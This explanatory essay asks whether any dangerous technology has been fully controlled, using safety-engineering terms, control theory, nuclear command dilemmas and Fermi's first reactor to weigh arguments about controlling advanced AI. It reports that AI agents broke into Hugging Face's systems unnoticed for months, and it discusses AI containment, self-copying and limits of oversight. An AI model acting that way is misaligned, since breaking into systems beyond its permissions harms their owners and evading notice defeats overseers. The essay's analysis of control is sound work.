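# Has any dangerous technology ever been fully controlled? The historical record and what it says about AI

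## The question and the words needed to discuss it

Controlling a dangerous technology means getting its benefits without the harm it can do. Engineers try to do this with valves, fuses and thick walls, and governments with licences, inspections, bans and treaties. These efforts have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and in recent years people have cited them as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Some argue that nobody has ever fully controlled a technology, so nobody will fully control AI. Others argue that people have always learned to manage their inventions and will manage this one too.

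What people expect from AI depends a lot on which past cases they compare it to. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out. Someone who starts from electricity will expect a long adjustment that ends well, while someone who starts from nuclear weapons probably won't.

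### Two appeals to history

In September, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made a recent version of the pessimistic appeal on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said that controlling an AI far smarter than people would take "a perpetual safety machine which will never, ever have a single slip up". He compared this to a perpetual motion machine and added, "I don't think that's a property of complex software systems". His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already drawn on evidence from several fields to argue that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled".

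Yampolskiy also said some of his colleagues respond that everyone knows no software is safe, and ask why he brings it up. They accept his premise but deny that anything alarming follows from it. The world already runs on software that nobody has made perfectly safe, so Yampolskiy needs another premise to get from imperfect safety to disaster. He says nobody has ever made a perfectly safe human either, but people are roughly equal in power, so a group can restrain one dangerous person. He expects that equality to disappear once a machine is vastly smarter than everybody. History alone cannot establish that claim about AI.

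Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, makes a similar appeal to history about a different problem. In an interview in Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he says that "the whole historical drift of technology is that it has never been contained". He argues that stone tools, fire, the printing press and electricity all spread everywhere and kept improving. He thinks containment looks almost impossible but has to be possible anyway. Suleyman is talking about machines that proliferate, while Yampolskiy is talking about machines that make mistakes, and either problem can occur without the other. "Control" has several other senses too, and all of them need to be distinguished before anyone can test the claim.

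The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, states the optimistic appeal clearly in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (September 2025). ITIF grants that AI's risks are real but expects them to be manageable for the foreseeable future, much as "every important technology has been in the past". It expects this to happen through evolving rules, better practices and refinements to the systems themselves. Electricity, fossil fuels, motor transport, telecommunications and computing all brought serious problems, including pollution and climate change, but ITIF judges their overall effect to have been overwhelmingly positive.

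A blunter version appears in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, November 2026), which proposes making companies watch what their AI is doing, as society already does with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants, all of which "basically work as long as someone has their eye on them".

Gyges and Yampolskiy even read the same event in opposite ways, and both readings are plausible. In July 2026, news emerged that OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gyges points out that no big incident has followed, and attributes this to the scare, which led companies to supervise their systems. Yampolskiy points out that the agents had been active for months before anyone noticed, and wonders what else people are failing to notice now.

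The underlying worry is much older than computers. Evan Zimmerman, writing in Palladium in August 2026, finds it in the philosopher Martin Heidegger and in writers of the 1820s, early in the Industrial Revolution. Heidegger thought technology had a power of its own that turned the logger in the forest into a cog of the timber industry. Some of the old alarms were about things that did happen, so an optimist would be too hasty in treating this history as a record of false alarms.

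### Three questions to ask of each case

The two appeals do not contradict each other as statements about the past. People could have managed every technology so far without fully controlling any of them, if "managed" means that the damage stayed bearable. The engineer Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, reports 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians, and about four million since the first in 1899. The car is clearly not under full control, yet nearly everybody regards it as an ordinary, manageable machine.

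Wittasek borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who used to ask first-year law students whether they would accept a malevolent god's offer to make life more pleasant for everyone in exchange for the lives of a thousand young people a year, chosen at random. Nearly all refused. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile. Whether a technology counts as "under control" depends partly on what people are used to.

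So "was it controlled?" is too coarse a question to put to the historical record. It helps to break it into three:

1. Did anyone understand the danger before the harm came?
2. Did anyone act on that understanding in time to prevent the harm?
3. Did people keep the technology in check afterwards, over the years of its use?

The answers can differ for a single technology. For the car, they are yes, no and partly. People knew that cars could kill before most families owned one, but millions still died, and traffic law and better engineering now keep deaths at a level the public tolerates.

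The answers can also depend on which harm one has in mind. *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) puts nuclear weapons first among past warnings that humanity might destroy itself. The manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued in 1955 came ten years too late for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but in time to warn of a war that could end civilisation. Dobie credits arms-control agreements, test bans and the fear of mutual destruction with having managed that threat "so far". Dobie's other main example is the biologist Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about pesticides that were already in widespread use. The book helped to launch the modern environmental movement, but a warning that comes after a technology is in widespread use can only limit the damage.

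The optimistic appeal rests mostly on the last of these questions. Perhaps the most careful statement of the optimistic position is an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which argues that AI is a "normal technology". It lists industries in which competing companies cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs: steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. The list is good evidence that societies can tame a dangerous industry, but much weaker evidence that they can do so before people get hurt, since in these industries the rules came after the neglect. In Gyges's argument, too, supervision comes after the break-in.

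For most technologies, this order of events is grim but tolerable. A boiler explodes, people die, and the next boilers are safer. This works only if enough people and institutions survive the first disaster to learn from it, and pessimists about AI think they might not. However, the pessimists' argument relies on a standard of no slip-ups ever, which no earlier technology met and hardly any needed to meet.

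### Hazards, triggers and safeguards: the pressure cooker

A pressure cooker is enough to explain most of the words safety engineers use to talk about dangers. Its sealed lid traps steam, which raises the pressure inside to about twice that of the surrounding air. Water then boils near 120 °C instead of 100 °C, so food cooks much faster.

A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, whether or not it ever does. In a pressure cooker, the hazard is the scalding water and steam under pressure, which are present every time the cooker is in use, even if it works faultlessly for thirty years. A *trigger* is the condition under which the hazard turns into harm. Two obvious triggers are pressure rising beyond what the pot can hold and somebody forcing the lid open too early. Both are *known triggers*, meaning that people identified them in advance and can measure them. For example, a manufacturer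 can pressurize a few pots in a workshop and record the pressure at which they fail.

A technology can cause harm in different ways. An *accident* is harm that nobody wanted, caused by a malfunction or a mistake, as when a bean skin blocks a pressure cooker's vent and the lid blows off. *Misuse* is harm that somebody causes on purpose. In April 2013, two brothers packed pressure cookers with explosives and set them off at the Boston Marathon, killing three people. A *side effect* is harm that comes from a machine working as it should. For example, steam from a cooker settles on the kitchen wall, and after some years the paint peels.

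Peeling paint is a minor problem, but side effects grow with the number of machines. Among the harms that ITIF lists for earlier technologies, pollution and climate change are side effects. They are easy to miss for a long time because nothing explodes or looks broken.

A *safeguard* is anything people add to keep a trigger from occurring or to limit the harm if it does. On a pressure cooker, a weighted valve lifts when the pressure gets too high, and a catch holds the lid shut until the pressure has dropped. Many cookers have a second vent in case the first clogs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay names the general types of safeguard and suggests using them for AI. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker stops operations when a measurement passes a set threshold; stock exchanges got new ones after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated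 high-speed trading is thought to have played a part. Redundancy means having spare critical components, like the cooker's second vent.

Safeguards against accidents often do nothing about misuse or side effects. The valve was no help in Boston, and it *causes* the damp wall.

Last, the *safety margin* is the deliberate distance between normal operation and the point of failure. Suppose a pressure cooker runs at 1 bar above the surrounding air, its valve opens at 1.5 bar, and the pot bursts at 5. The margin is 4 bar, and the valve opens early in that range, which leaves room for a worn seal, a careless cook or a bad batch of steel. A manufacturer who didn't know the bursting pressure could still build a thicker pot, but couldn't say how much margin it had.

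### What "advanced AI" refers to, and how developers make it

"Advanced AI" covers today's strongest general-purpose systems, such as large language models (systems trained on enormous amounts of text that can converse, write programs and carry out tasks), and the more capable systems that companies are trying to build next. Those future systems are often called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) gives the usual short definitions, in which AGI can match human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it.

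The two appeals conflict partly because people have different items on this scale in mind. Gyges's claim that one can simply unplug an AI is about "the AI we have now", while Yampolskiy's impossibility claim is about superintelligence. Yampolskiy is happy with narrow AI tools that each do one job.

Unlike a pressure cooker or an ordinary computer program, all these systems get their behavior through machine learning. Instead of writing the rules line by line, the programmer supplies examples and lets a procedure find the rules. The thing that learns is usually a neural network, essentially a huge table of numbers that turns an input into an output. At the start of training, the numbers produce nonsense. The procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this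 an immense number of times. A language model first spends a long stage of training learning to predict the next piece of a text. Later stages reward answers and actions that the developers prefer.

At the end of training, the developers have a system that works, often very well, and a table of numbers that no person wrote. Reading the numbers doesn't reveal much. Researchers can sometimes work out that one part of a network responds to faces, for example, but as Yampolskiy remarks, this gives little information about the network as a whole. Developers therefore find out what a system does largely by trying it.

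Testing an AI system can mislead its developers, even when the system is small and has a single task. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned to use, without anyone writing a rule for it, was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis.

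A lecture at Gresham College (2026) also draws the line between narrow and general-purpose systems. Engineers can test, verify and certify a narrow system because they can check its output against a right answer, although the sepsis tool shows that they can get this wrong. A general-purpose model takes on an open-ended range of tasks, often in ways its makers did not foresee, and has no single standard of correctness. Developers rely instead on filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring the model's behavior, and keeping people involved in decisions. These are safeguards, like the valve and the catch on the lid. But developers have no measurement of the point at which a given model becomes dangerous, the equivalent of the burst pressure, so they cannot work out a margin.

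## What it means to control a technology

The pressure cookers that blew up in Boston had nothing wrong with them. Their manufacturers had the steam under control, but no say over who bought the pots or what the buyers put inside. People who ask whether a technology is "under control" can mean at least six different things:

- *Command*: the technology does what its operator tells it to do.
- *Containment*: it stays inside a physical or digital boundary.
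- *Stopping or recall*: people can switch it off, or get it back, after they have set it going.
- *Control of side effects*: the harm it does while working properly stays within bounds.
- *Control of possession*: only the people who are supposed to have it can get it.
- *Control of use*: the people who have it use it only for permitted purposes.

A technology can do well on one of these and badly on another. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a novice enchants a broom to do his chores. He has command of the broom, in a literal sense, but he doesn't know how to stop it, and it carries on until the house floods. When he chops it in half, he has two brooms. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts how Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), used stories like this to warn about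 machines that learn.

The same essay points out that the fable takes the designer's point of view, and contrasts it with the story of Jessica, a fictional teenager whom the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity based on many real cases. Jessica's old hand-me-down laptop records her through its camera and microphone without her knowledge. Someone else has excellent command of the laptop. All six senses of control therefore also need to specify who has the control.

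### What counts as obeying

Obedience is hard to define, even though command sounds like the simplest of the six. *On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four types of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who says "Please stop the car!"

Under *explicit* control, a car told to stop does so immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a toilet and stops at the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it stops at the gym without being told to, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

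Yampolskiy's examples of control range from a self-driving car that stops in the middle of the highway when told to, to one that takes its passenger to the gym without being asked. He thinks neither extreme is acceptable, because people who keep control can give contradictory or malevolent orders, and people who hand it over are no longer in charge. This is part of his argument that nobody can control advanced AI. The dilemma is real at the extremes, but it seems weaker in the middle. A car that responds to the same order by pulling over onto the shoulder is fairly obedient and fairly safe, and taxi drivers manage this every day. But no machine can obey every order perfectly and also never do harm, because some of the orders will be harmful.

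The debate about autonomous weapons produced another account of what control should require. Diplomats and campaigners wanted "meaningful human control" over such weapons but had trouble defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from the observation that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. A person whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on controls very little. The paper proposes two conditions for meaningful control.

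The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The program made no mistakes, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Epic's sepsis tool had much the same fault, because it partly detected the doctor's prescription.

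The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designed or used it and was in a position to understand it. The idea comes from ordinary judgments about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals, so the idea covers who commands a system much better than what the system is used for. The reasons a system tracks also don't have to be its operator's. A car that won't stop on the highway may be tracking the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic code. Because no real system tracks reasons perfectly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a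 threshold for reliability.

### Full control and adequate control

People often mix up two standards of control. *Full control* means that the technology always does what its operators intend and never causes serious unintended harm. *Adequate control* means that the remaining chance and size of harm are below a stated limit. A single fatal accident disproves full control but may be compatible with adequate control, depending on the limit.

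A limit on harm has to specify how much harm is allowed, over what period, and from how many machines. Suppose a government allows a type of chemical plant a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly explosion per year. Over fifty years, one such plant has about a 5% chance of exploding. If the country has a hundred of them, the chance of at least one explosion in those fifty years is above 99%, even if every plant meets the standard.

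Yampolskiy argues that adequate control isn't enough for the largest dangers. He writes that with potential existential impacts (ones that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) "there is no such thing as partial safety". He is right that extinction can't be partial, but its probability can vary. A one-in-a-million risk is much better than a one-in-ten risk, so it still makes sense to set a limit on the probability, even if the limit should be extremely low. How low it should be, and whether anyone could show that a technology met it, are separate problems.

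Nuclear weapons show why even a well-funded organisation that knows exactly what it wants may have to settle for less than full control. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes what Peter Feaver named the *always/never dilemma*. Political leaders demanded that nuclear weapons always be available for use, even after a surprise attack, and that nobody ever use them by accident or without authorisation.

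A system that gets better at blocking false launch orders can get worse at letting genuine ones through, and vice versa. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 1% of genuine orders and wrongly lets through 10% of false ones. A cautious designer might require every order to pass three independent checks of this kind. Only one false order in a thousand would then get through, but the system would block about 3% of genuine ones. A designer worried about surprise attack might instead accept any order that passes at least one of the three. The system would then block only one genuine order in a million, but it would let through about 27% of false ones.

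The actual measures were cruder than this, but they involved the same conflict between "always" and "never". In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to reach the president. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, as many as seven senior commanders held such authority. This *pre-delegation* protected the "always" half, since an enemy could no longer disarm the United States by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. But as Feaver and Geers explain, it could work only if commanders already had everything needed to give a valid launch order, which meant they could also give an unauthorised order that looked valid to everyone below them. Coded locks on the weapons protect the "never" half, but they would have defeated the purpose of pre-delegation unless the commanders had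 the codes.

Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that elected civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Pre-delegation strained this requirement too. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states that delegate this control early in a crisis also make the crisis more dangerous.

In principle, a communication line that survived any attack would help with both halves of the dilemma, because genuine orders would get through and leaders would have less reason to delegate. Feaver and Geers argue that hardening the network against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could do it at all, so designers face the trade-off whatever their technology and budget. The political scientist Scott Sagan concludes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the commanders "have been asked to do the impossible",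 in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. He judges that they did worse than the public knew at the time, given the near misses, but better than anyone should have expected.

Most machines avoid the dilemma because they have a safe state. When a lift's controls detect a fault, they stop the lift, which only delays the passengers. A nuclear deterrent has no safe state, because its owners also count it as a failure if a weapon doesn't fire when ordered.

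### What engineers mean by "controllable"

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has an exact definition. Engineers describe a system by its *state*, a list x of the numbers that matter, and in the simplest cases they write:

x′ = Ax + Bu

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the input the operator chooses. A and B are matrices (tables of numbers). A describes how the system changes by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is *controllable* if the operator can choose inputs that take it from any state to any other in a finite time.

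*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives a way to test whether a system is controllable without trying every input. A system with n state variables is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B together have *rank* n, which means that they point in n independent directions. With two variables and one input, the system is controllable if B and AB do not lie on the same line. Roughly, B is the direction in which the input first pushes the state, and AB is the direction in which the system's own motion then carries that push.

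Two leaking water tanks make a good example, with equations from LTH's *Linear Systems, 2019*, a lecture course at Lund University's engineering faculty in Sweden. One pipe feeds both tanks equally. The water levels are x₁ and x₂, and u is the flow. If the tanks are identical:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u
x₂′ = −x₂ + u

B is (1, 1), and A multiplies each entry by −1, so AB is (−1, −1). These vectors lie on the same line, so the rank is 1 and the system is uncontrollable. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference between the levels changes at the rate −(x₁ − x₂), which does not depend on u. If the levels start 10 cm apart, they will be 3.7 cm apart after one unit of time, whatever anyone does with the tap.

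Now let the second tank leak twice as fast:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u
x₂′ = −2x₂ + u

B is still (1, 1), but AB is (−1, −2), which points in another direction, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. The operator can use the different leak rates. For example, if both levels start at 10 cm, closing the tap for one unit of time leaves 3.7 cm in the first tank and 1.4 cm in the second. *Advanced Control Systems* (Hogg, 2025) works through an electrical circuit that likewise becomes uncontrollable when its two branches respond at exactly the same speed.

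This definition differs from the everyday meaning of control in ways that matter for safety. The identical tanks are uncontrollable in this sense but harmless, because the difference between their levels shrinks by itself. If a higher level instead made a tank fill faster, the difference would grow without end, and no setting of the tap could prevent it.

Controllable systems can still be hard to keep safe. In the second pair of tanks, the levels stay constant only when x₁ = u and x₂ = u/2, so the first must be twice as high as the second. The operator can bring the two tanks to equal levels but can't hold them there. The mathematics also puts no limit on u, which can even be negative, as if the pipe could suck water back out. Pellegrino (2023), in *Control Theory*, notes the absurd consequence that the operator can reach any reachable state as quickly as desired, which isn't true of a car.

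### Requisite variety

The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby asked how much a controller must be able to do. He called the number of different states something can take its *variety*. If a regulator (anything meant to keep conditions as they should be) responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the outcomes will differ, and at most one of them can be the desired one. To block every disturbance, the regulator therefore needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances, a point Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety" (quoted by the Cybernetics Society).

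Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the law as a formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K stands for *buffering*, whatever absorbs disturbances passively before the regulator has to act. The subtraction works because variety is measured in bits, so two possibilities count as 1 bit, four as 2 and eight as 3.

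Suppose a hospital may receive patients with any of eight poisons, each of which needs its own antidote, but stocks only four antidotes. The formula gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit, which means at least two kinds of outcome, and in one of them the patient presumably dies. The hospital can buy the other four antidotes, or it can give every patient charcoal first. If charcoal halves the number of poisons that still need to be told apart, K is 1 bit, and four antidotes may be enough.

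The law allows a simple thing to control a complicated one because it includes a term for buffering, K, so it doesn't rule out people controlling a machine cleverer than themselves. A locked door, for example, is much simpler than a person but can still keep one in a room. Containment works largely by buffering, and it lasts as long as the wall stops everything the system inside can do. But the more kinds of action a system has available, the harder it is to be sure that one wall stops them all.

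### Control needs a correct model

Kalman's test and Ashby's law are theorems about a description of a system, so they can give a false answer if the description is wrong. Suppose the second tank's leak is half clogged, and the tank now drains at the same speed as the first. The rank calculated from the old description is still 2, but the real tanks have become uncontrollable. Similarly, the hospital that stocks eight antidotes for eight poisons no longer satisfies Ashby's law once a patient arrives with a ninth poison.

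Experiments don't always reveal the mistake. Kalman's main result is that engineers can identify only the part of a system that is both controllable and *observable*, meaning that it shows up in the outputs, by watching how outputs respond to inputs. They could build an excellent model of the first two tanks this way and never detect a third that had neither a tap nor a gauge, even if it was about to overflow.

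In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as cases of inadequate control. Traditional safety engineering looks for a broken part or a human error and tries to prevent that failure. In Leveson's theory, safety consists of constraints on what the system may do, such as "the pressure in the reactor must never exceed this value", and an accident happens when nothing enforces them adequately. The theory takes four conditions for control from Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out its current state. The controller can be a computer or a person, and Leveson later extends the analysis to managers and government inspectors.

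A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows what the theory adds. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with ethylbenzene, a liquid that began to react with the pellets and give off gas. An automatic system then closed the route to the flare, the stack where the plant burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. The reactor exploded, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

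Every safety device worked as its designers intended until the vessels burst. The operators had turned up the heat because they thought that the reactor was starting too slowly and that the alarms were normal. The underlying problem was that operators and designers both wrongly believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the test. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell installations, though without an explosion.

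A search for broken parts would have found little at Moerdijk, which is a strong argument for Leveson's approach. The approach also suits software, which doesn't wear out and often causes accidents by doing exactly what its programmers wrote. But the theory is so broad that almost any accident could be counted afterwards as inadequate control. Its value depends on whether it helps engineers find the missing constraint before an accident, and Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared it with older methods.

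Leveson also measures risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This is hard to reconcile with adequate control, which requires a limit on both quantities. But estimates of probability can miss a hazard entirely. Before the explosion, anyone at Moerdijk who had estimated the chance of a runaway reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst would have put it at zero.

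### The six senses applied to four technologies

The table applies the six senses to a lift, dynamite, a virus that has escaped into the human population, and a nuclear arsenal.

| | Lift | Dynamite | Released virus | Nuclear arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Yes, with rare faults | Mostly; charges can misfire | No | Mostly, within the always/never conflict |
| Containment | Yes, in its shaft | In storage, yes; once fired, no | No | Weapons, yes; fallout, no |
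| Stopping or recall | Yes | Only before it goes off | Rarely; vaccines and quarantine help | Before launch; nobody can call back a missile |
| Side effects | Yes; they are slight | Partly; fumes and flying rock | No | Partly; waste and fallout from tests |
| Possession | Hardly matters | Partly; licences, but also theft | No; anyone can catch it | Partly; a few states, but more than in 1945 |
| Use | Mostly; hard to misuse | Partly; quarries, but also bombings | No; it needs no user | So far; none in war since 1945 |

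The lift is the best controlled of these examples, because it has a shaft and a brake and criminals have little use for it. With the virus, people can still control little beyond their own behavior. Control over dynamite and nuclear weapons is mixed, for different reasons. A quarry worker can do little about a stick of dynamite once it has gone off, but the damage from one stick is limited. Governments guard nuclear weapons far more closely, but one failure could be far worse.

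No column has a yes in every row, and simpler technologies don't do much better. A kitchen knife moves as the cook moves it, stays where it is put and stops when the cook stops. But it can slip and cut the cook, almost anyone can buy one, and some people use one to stab others. If control means full control in all six senses, the kitchen knife is not controlled. Yampolskiy does allow one exception, a simple tic-tac-toe program, which he calls "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe" because a programmer can check all of its code. But his claim is about the program's behavior, not how people use it, and someone could still cause an accident by playing it while driving.

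"No technology has ever been fully controlled" is therefore true, or nearly so, but it applies to cutlery as much as to hydrogen bombs. A claim that evidence could support or undermine would need a specific meaning of "controlled" and a specific limit. One example is the claim that no company can keep the yearly chance of its AI copying itself onto outside computers below one in a thousand.

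## Nuclear chain reactions, a danger with a known trigger

Before anybody had built a nuclear reactor, physicists worked out what would set off a runaway chain reaction and how to tell how close they were to one. This was almost as good as finding the limit by testing a reactor until it failed, which nobody would want to do, though the maker of a pressure cooker can do it by bursting a few pots.

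Four conditions make it possible to manage a danger in advance like this:

1. People understand the mechanism that causes the harm.
2. They can calculate the threshold at which it starts.
3. They can measure their distance from the threshold.
4. They have a safeguard that acts faster than the process it has to stop.

A pressure cooker's valve easily acts in time because it lifts at once, while the pressure takes minutes to build. A nuclear chain reaction seems at first too fast to control, since each step takes a thousandth of a second or less.

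### Fission and the multiplication factor

According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in the nuclei of atoms) could set off a reaction that released more than one new neutron, the reactions would multiply. Szilard kept the idea secret because of its military uses, although no one yet knew of a nucleus that behaved this way. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called *fission*. By April 1939 a French team had measured the neutrons released by fission and found enough for a chain reaction.

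Each fission releases energy and two or three neutrons, as the engineer Hank Kosmata explains in *Nuclear History*. Some of these neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and other atoms absorb some of the rest, so not all of them split another nucleus. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate and physicists call the material *critical*, which is the normal state of a working reactor. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

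Engineers can change k in several ways. A larger lump has less surface for its size, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes and k rises. Adding a material that absorbs neutrons, such as cadmium, lowers k. Slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235, so many reactors contain a *moderator*, such as graphite, which slows neutrons without absorbing many.

### One minute of growth

Suppose a reactor contains N neutrons and one generation lasts l seconds on average. One generation later it contains kN neutrons, an increase of (k − 1)N. When k is only slightly above 1, this amounts to exponential growth:

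N(t) = N₀ e^(t/T), where T = l/(k − 1)

T is the reactor *period*, the time in which the power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Almost all the neutrons from fission are *prompt*, meaning they come out immediately. In a graphite reactor, a prompt neutron takes about 0.001 seconds to slow down and cause the next fission. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are *delayed*. The fragments of the split nucleus emit them about 13 seconds later on average. Though few, these delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.085 seconds, because 0.0065 × 13 is roughly 0.085.

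For k = 1.001, the difference is enormous:

| | Generation time l | Period T | Growth in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt neutrons alone | 0.001 s | 1 s | about 10²⁶ times |
| With delayed neutrons | 0.085 s | 85 s | about 2 times |

A reactor would destroy itself before its power could grow 10²⁶ times. Delayed neutrons slow the rise enough for an operator to notice it, think and push in a control rod.

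This works only while the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. If k rises above about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. This second threshold is called *prompt criticality*. At k = 1.01, the power of the same graphite reactor would grow about thirtyfold every second. Reactor operators therefore keep k between 1 and 1.0065, and the formula with the average generation time is a fair approximation only near the bottom of that range.

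Nobody designed the delayed neutrons. If uranium had released none, people could still have understood, calculated and measured the danger, but controlling a reactor by hand would have been nearly impossible.

### Chicago, December 1942

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, or *pile*, in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. It was a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. The team was working toward larger reactors that could make plutonium for bombs, but it also had to avoid an accident in the middle of a city.

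According to Argonne National Laboratory, the physicist Arthur Compton recalled Fermi working out the equation for the critical size of such a pile at a blackboard. To use the equation, the team needed to know how good its materials were. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team built smaller piles that could not become critical, placed a source of neutrons at the bottom, and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out higher up. From these measurements the physicists calculated k for an infinitely large pile, from which no neutrons could escape. It was 1.07 for uranium metal in the best graphite, 1.039 for uranium oxide in the same graphite, and 1.032 for the oxide in poorer graphite. Because these values were only slightly above 1, the real pile had to be huge.

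The team then built the pile layer by layer, measuring its distance from the threshold after each step. It could do this because a pile's distance from criticality can be measured while the pile is still harmless. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, and each neutron they release starts a short chain. The chain contains on average 1 + k + k² + ... neutrons, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999.

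Every night, the physicists left a piece of indium foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius R (in centimeters) by this activity A, which gave a number that would fall to zero at the critical size. Here are some of Fermi's readings:

| Layers built | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
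|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the readings for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero near layer 49. A line through the last two readings reaches zero at layer 56, which turned out to be right. The early estimate was too low because the readings fall more slowly as the pile grows. A team relying on it would have become careful too soon, which is safer than becoming careful too late.

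The original plan had been less accurate. It called for a sphere of about 75 layers, and the team had a tent of rubberized balloon cloth ready in case it needed to pump out the air to reach criticality. Fermi concluded that the estimate of k from the small piles was probably 0.003 or 0.004 too low, an error about half the width of the band between critical and prompt critical. If the team had built the whole sphere without measuring, it would have passed the critical threshold without knowing it.

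*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because engineers "know exactly what concentration of fissile material" sets off a chain reaction. That is fair now that nuclear engineering is an established field, but in 1942 physicists knew the threshold only roughly. They were safe because they could take measurements as they approached it.

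They also had several ways to stop the reaction. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, they put cadmium strips into slots in it and took them out only once a day to check how close it was to criticality. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile below criticality. Two safety rods were held outside the pile by catches, with weights to pull them in. Any of three separate detectors, or a break anywhere in the shutdown system's electrical line, could trigger an automatic shutdown, and the safety rods then took about two seconds to go in.

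On December 2, with the pile 57 layers high, the team withdrew the last cadmium rod in steps. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Fermi sent everybody to lunch shortly before the pile went critical, since he was sure that pulling the rod out further would make it critical. The chain reaction began at 3:42 that afternoon, and the power rose to about half a watt before the automatic device pulled in the safety rods.

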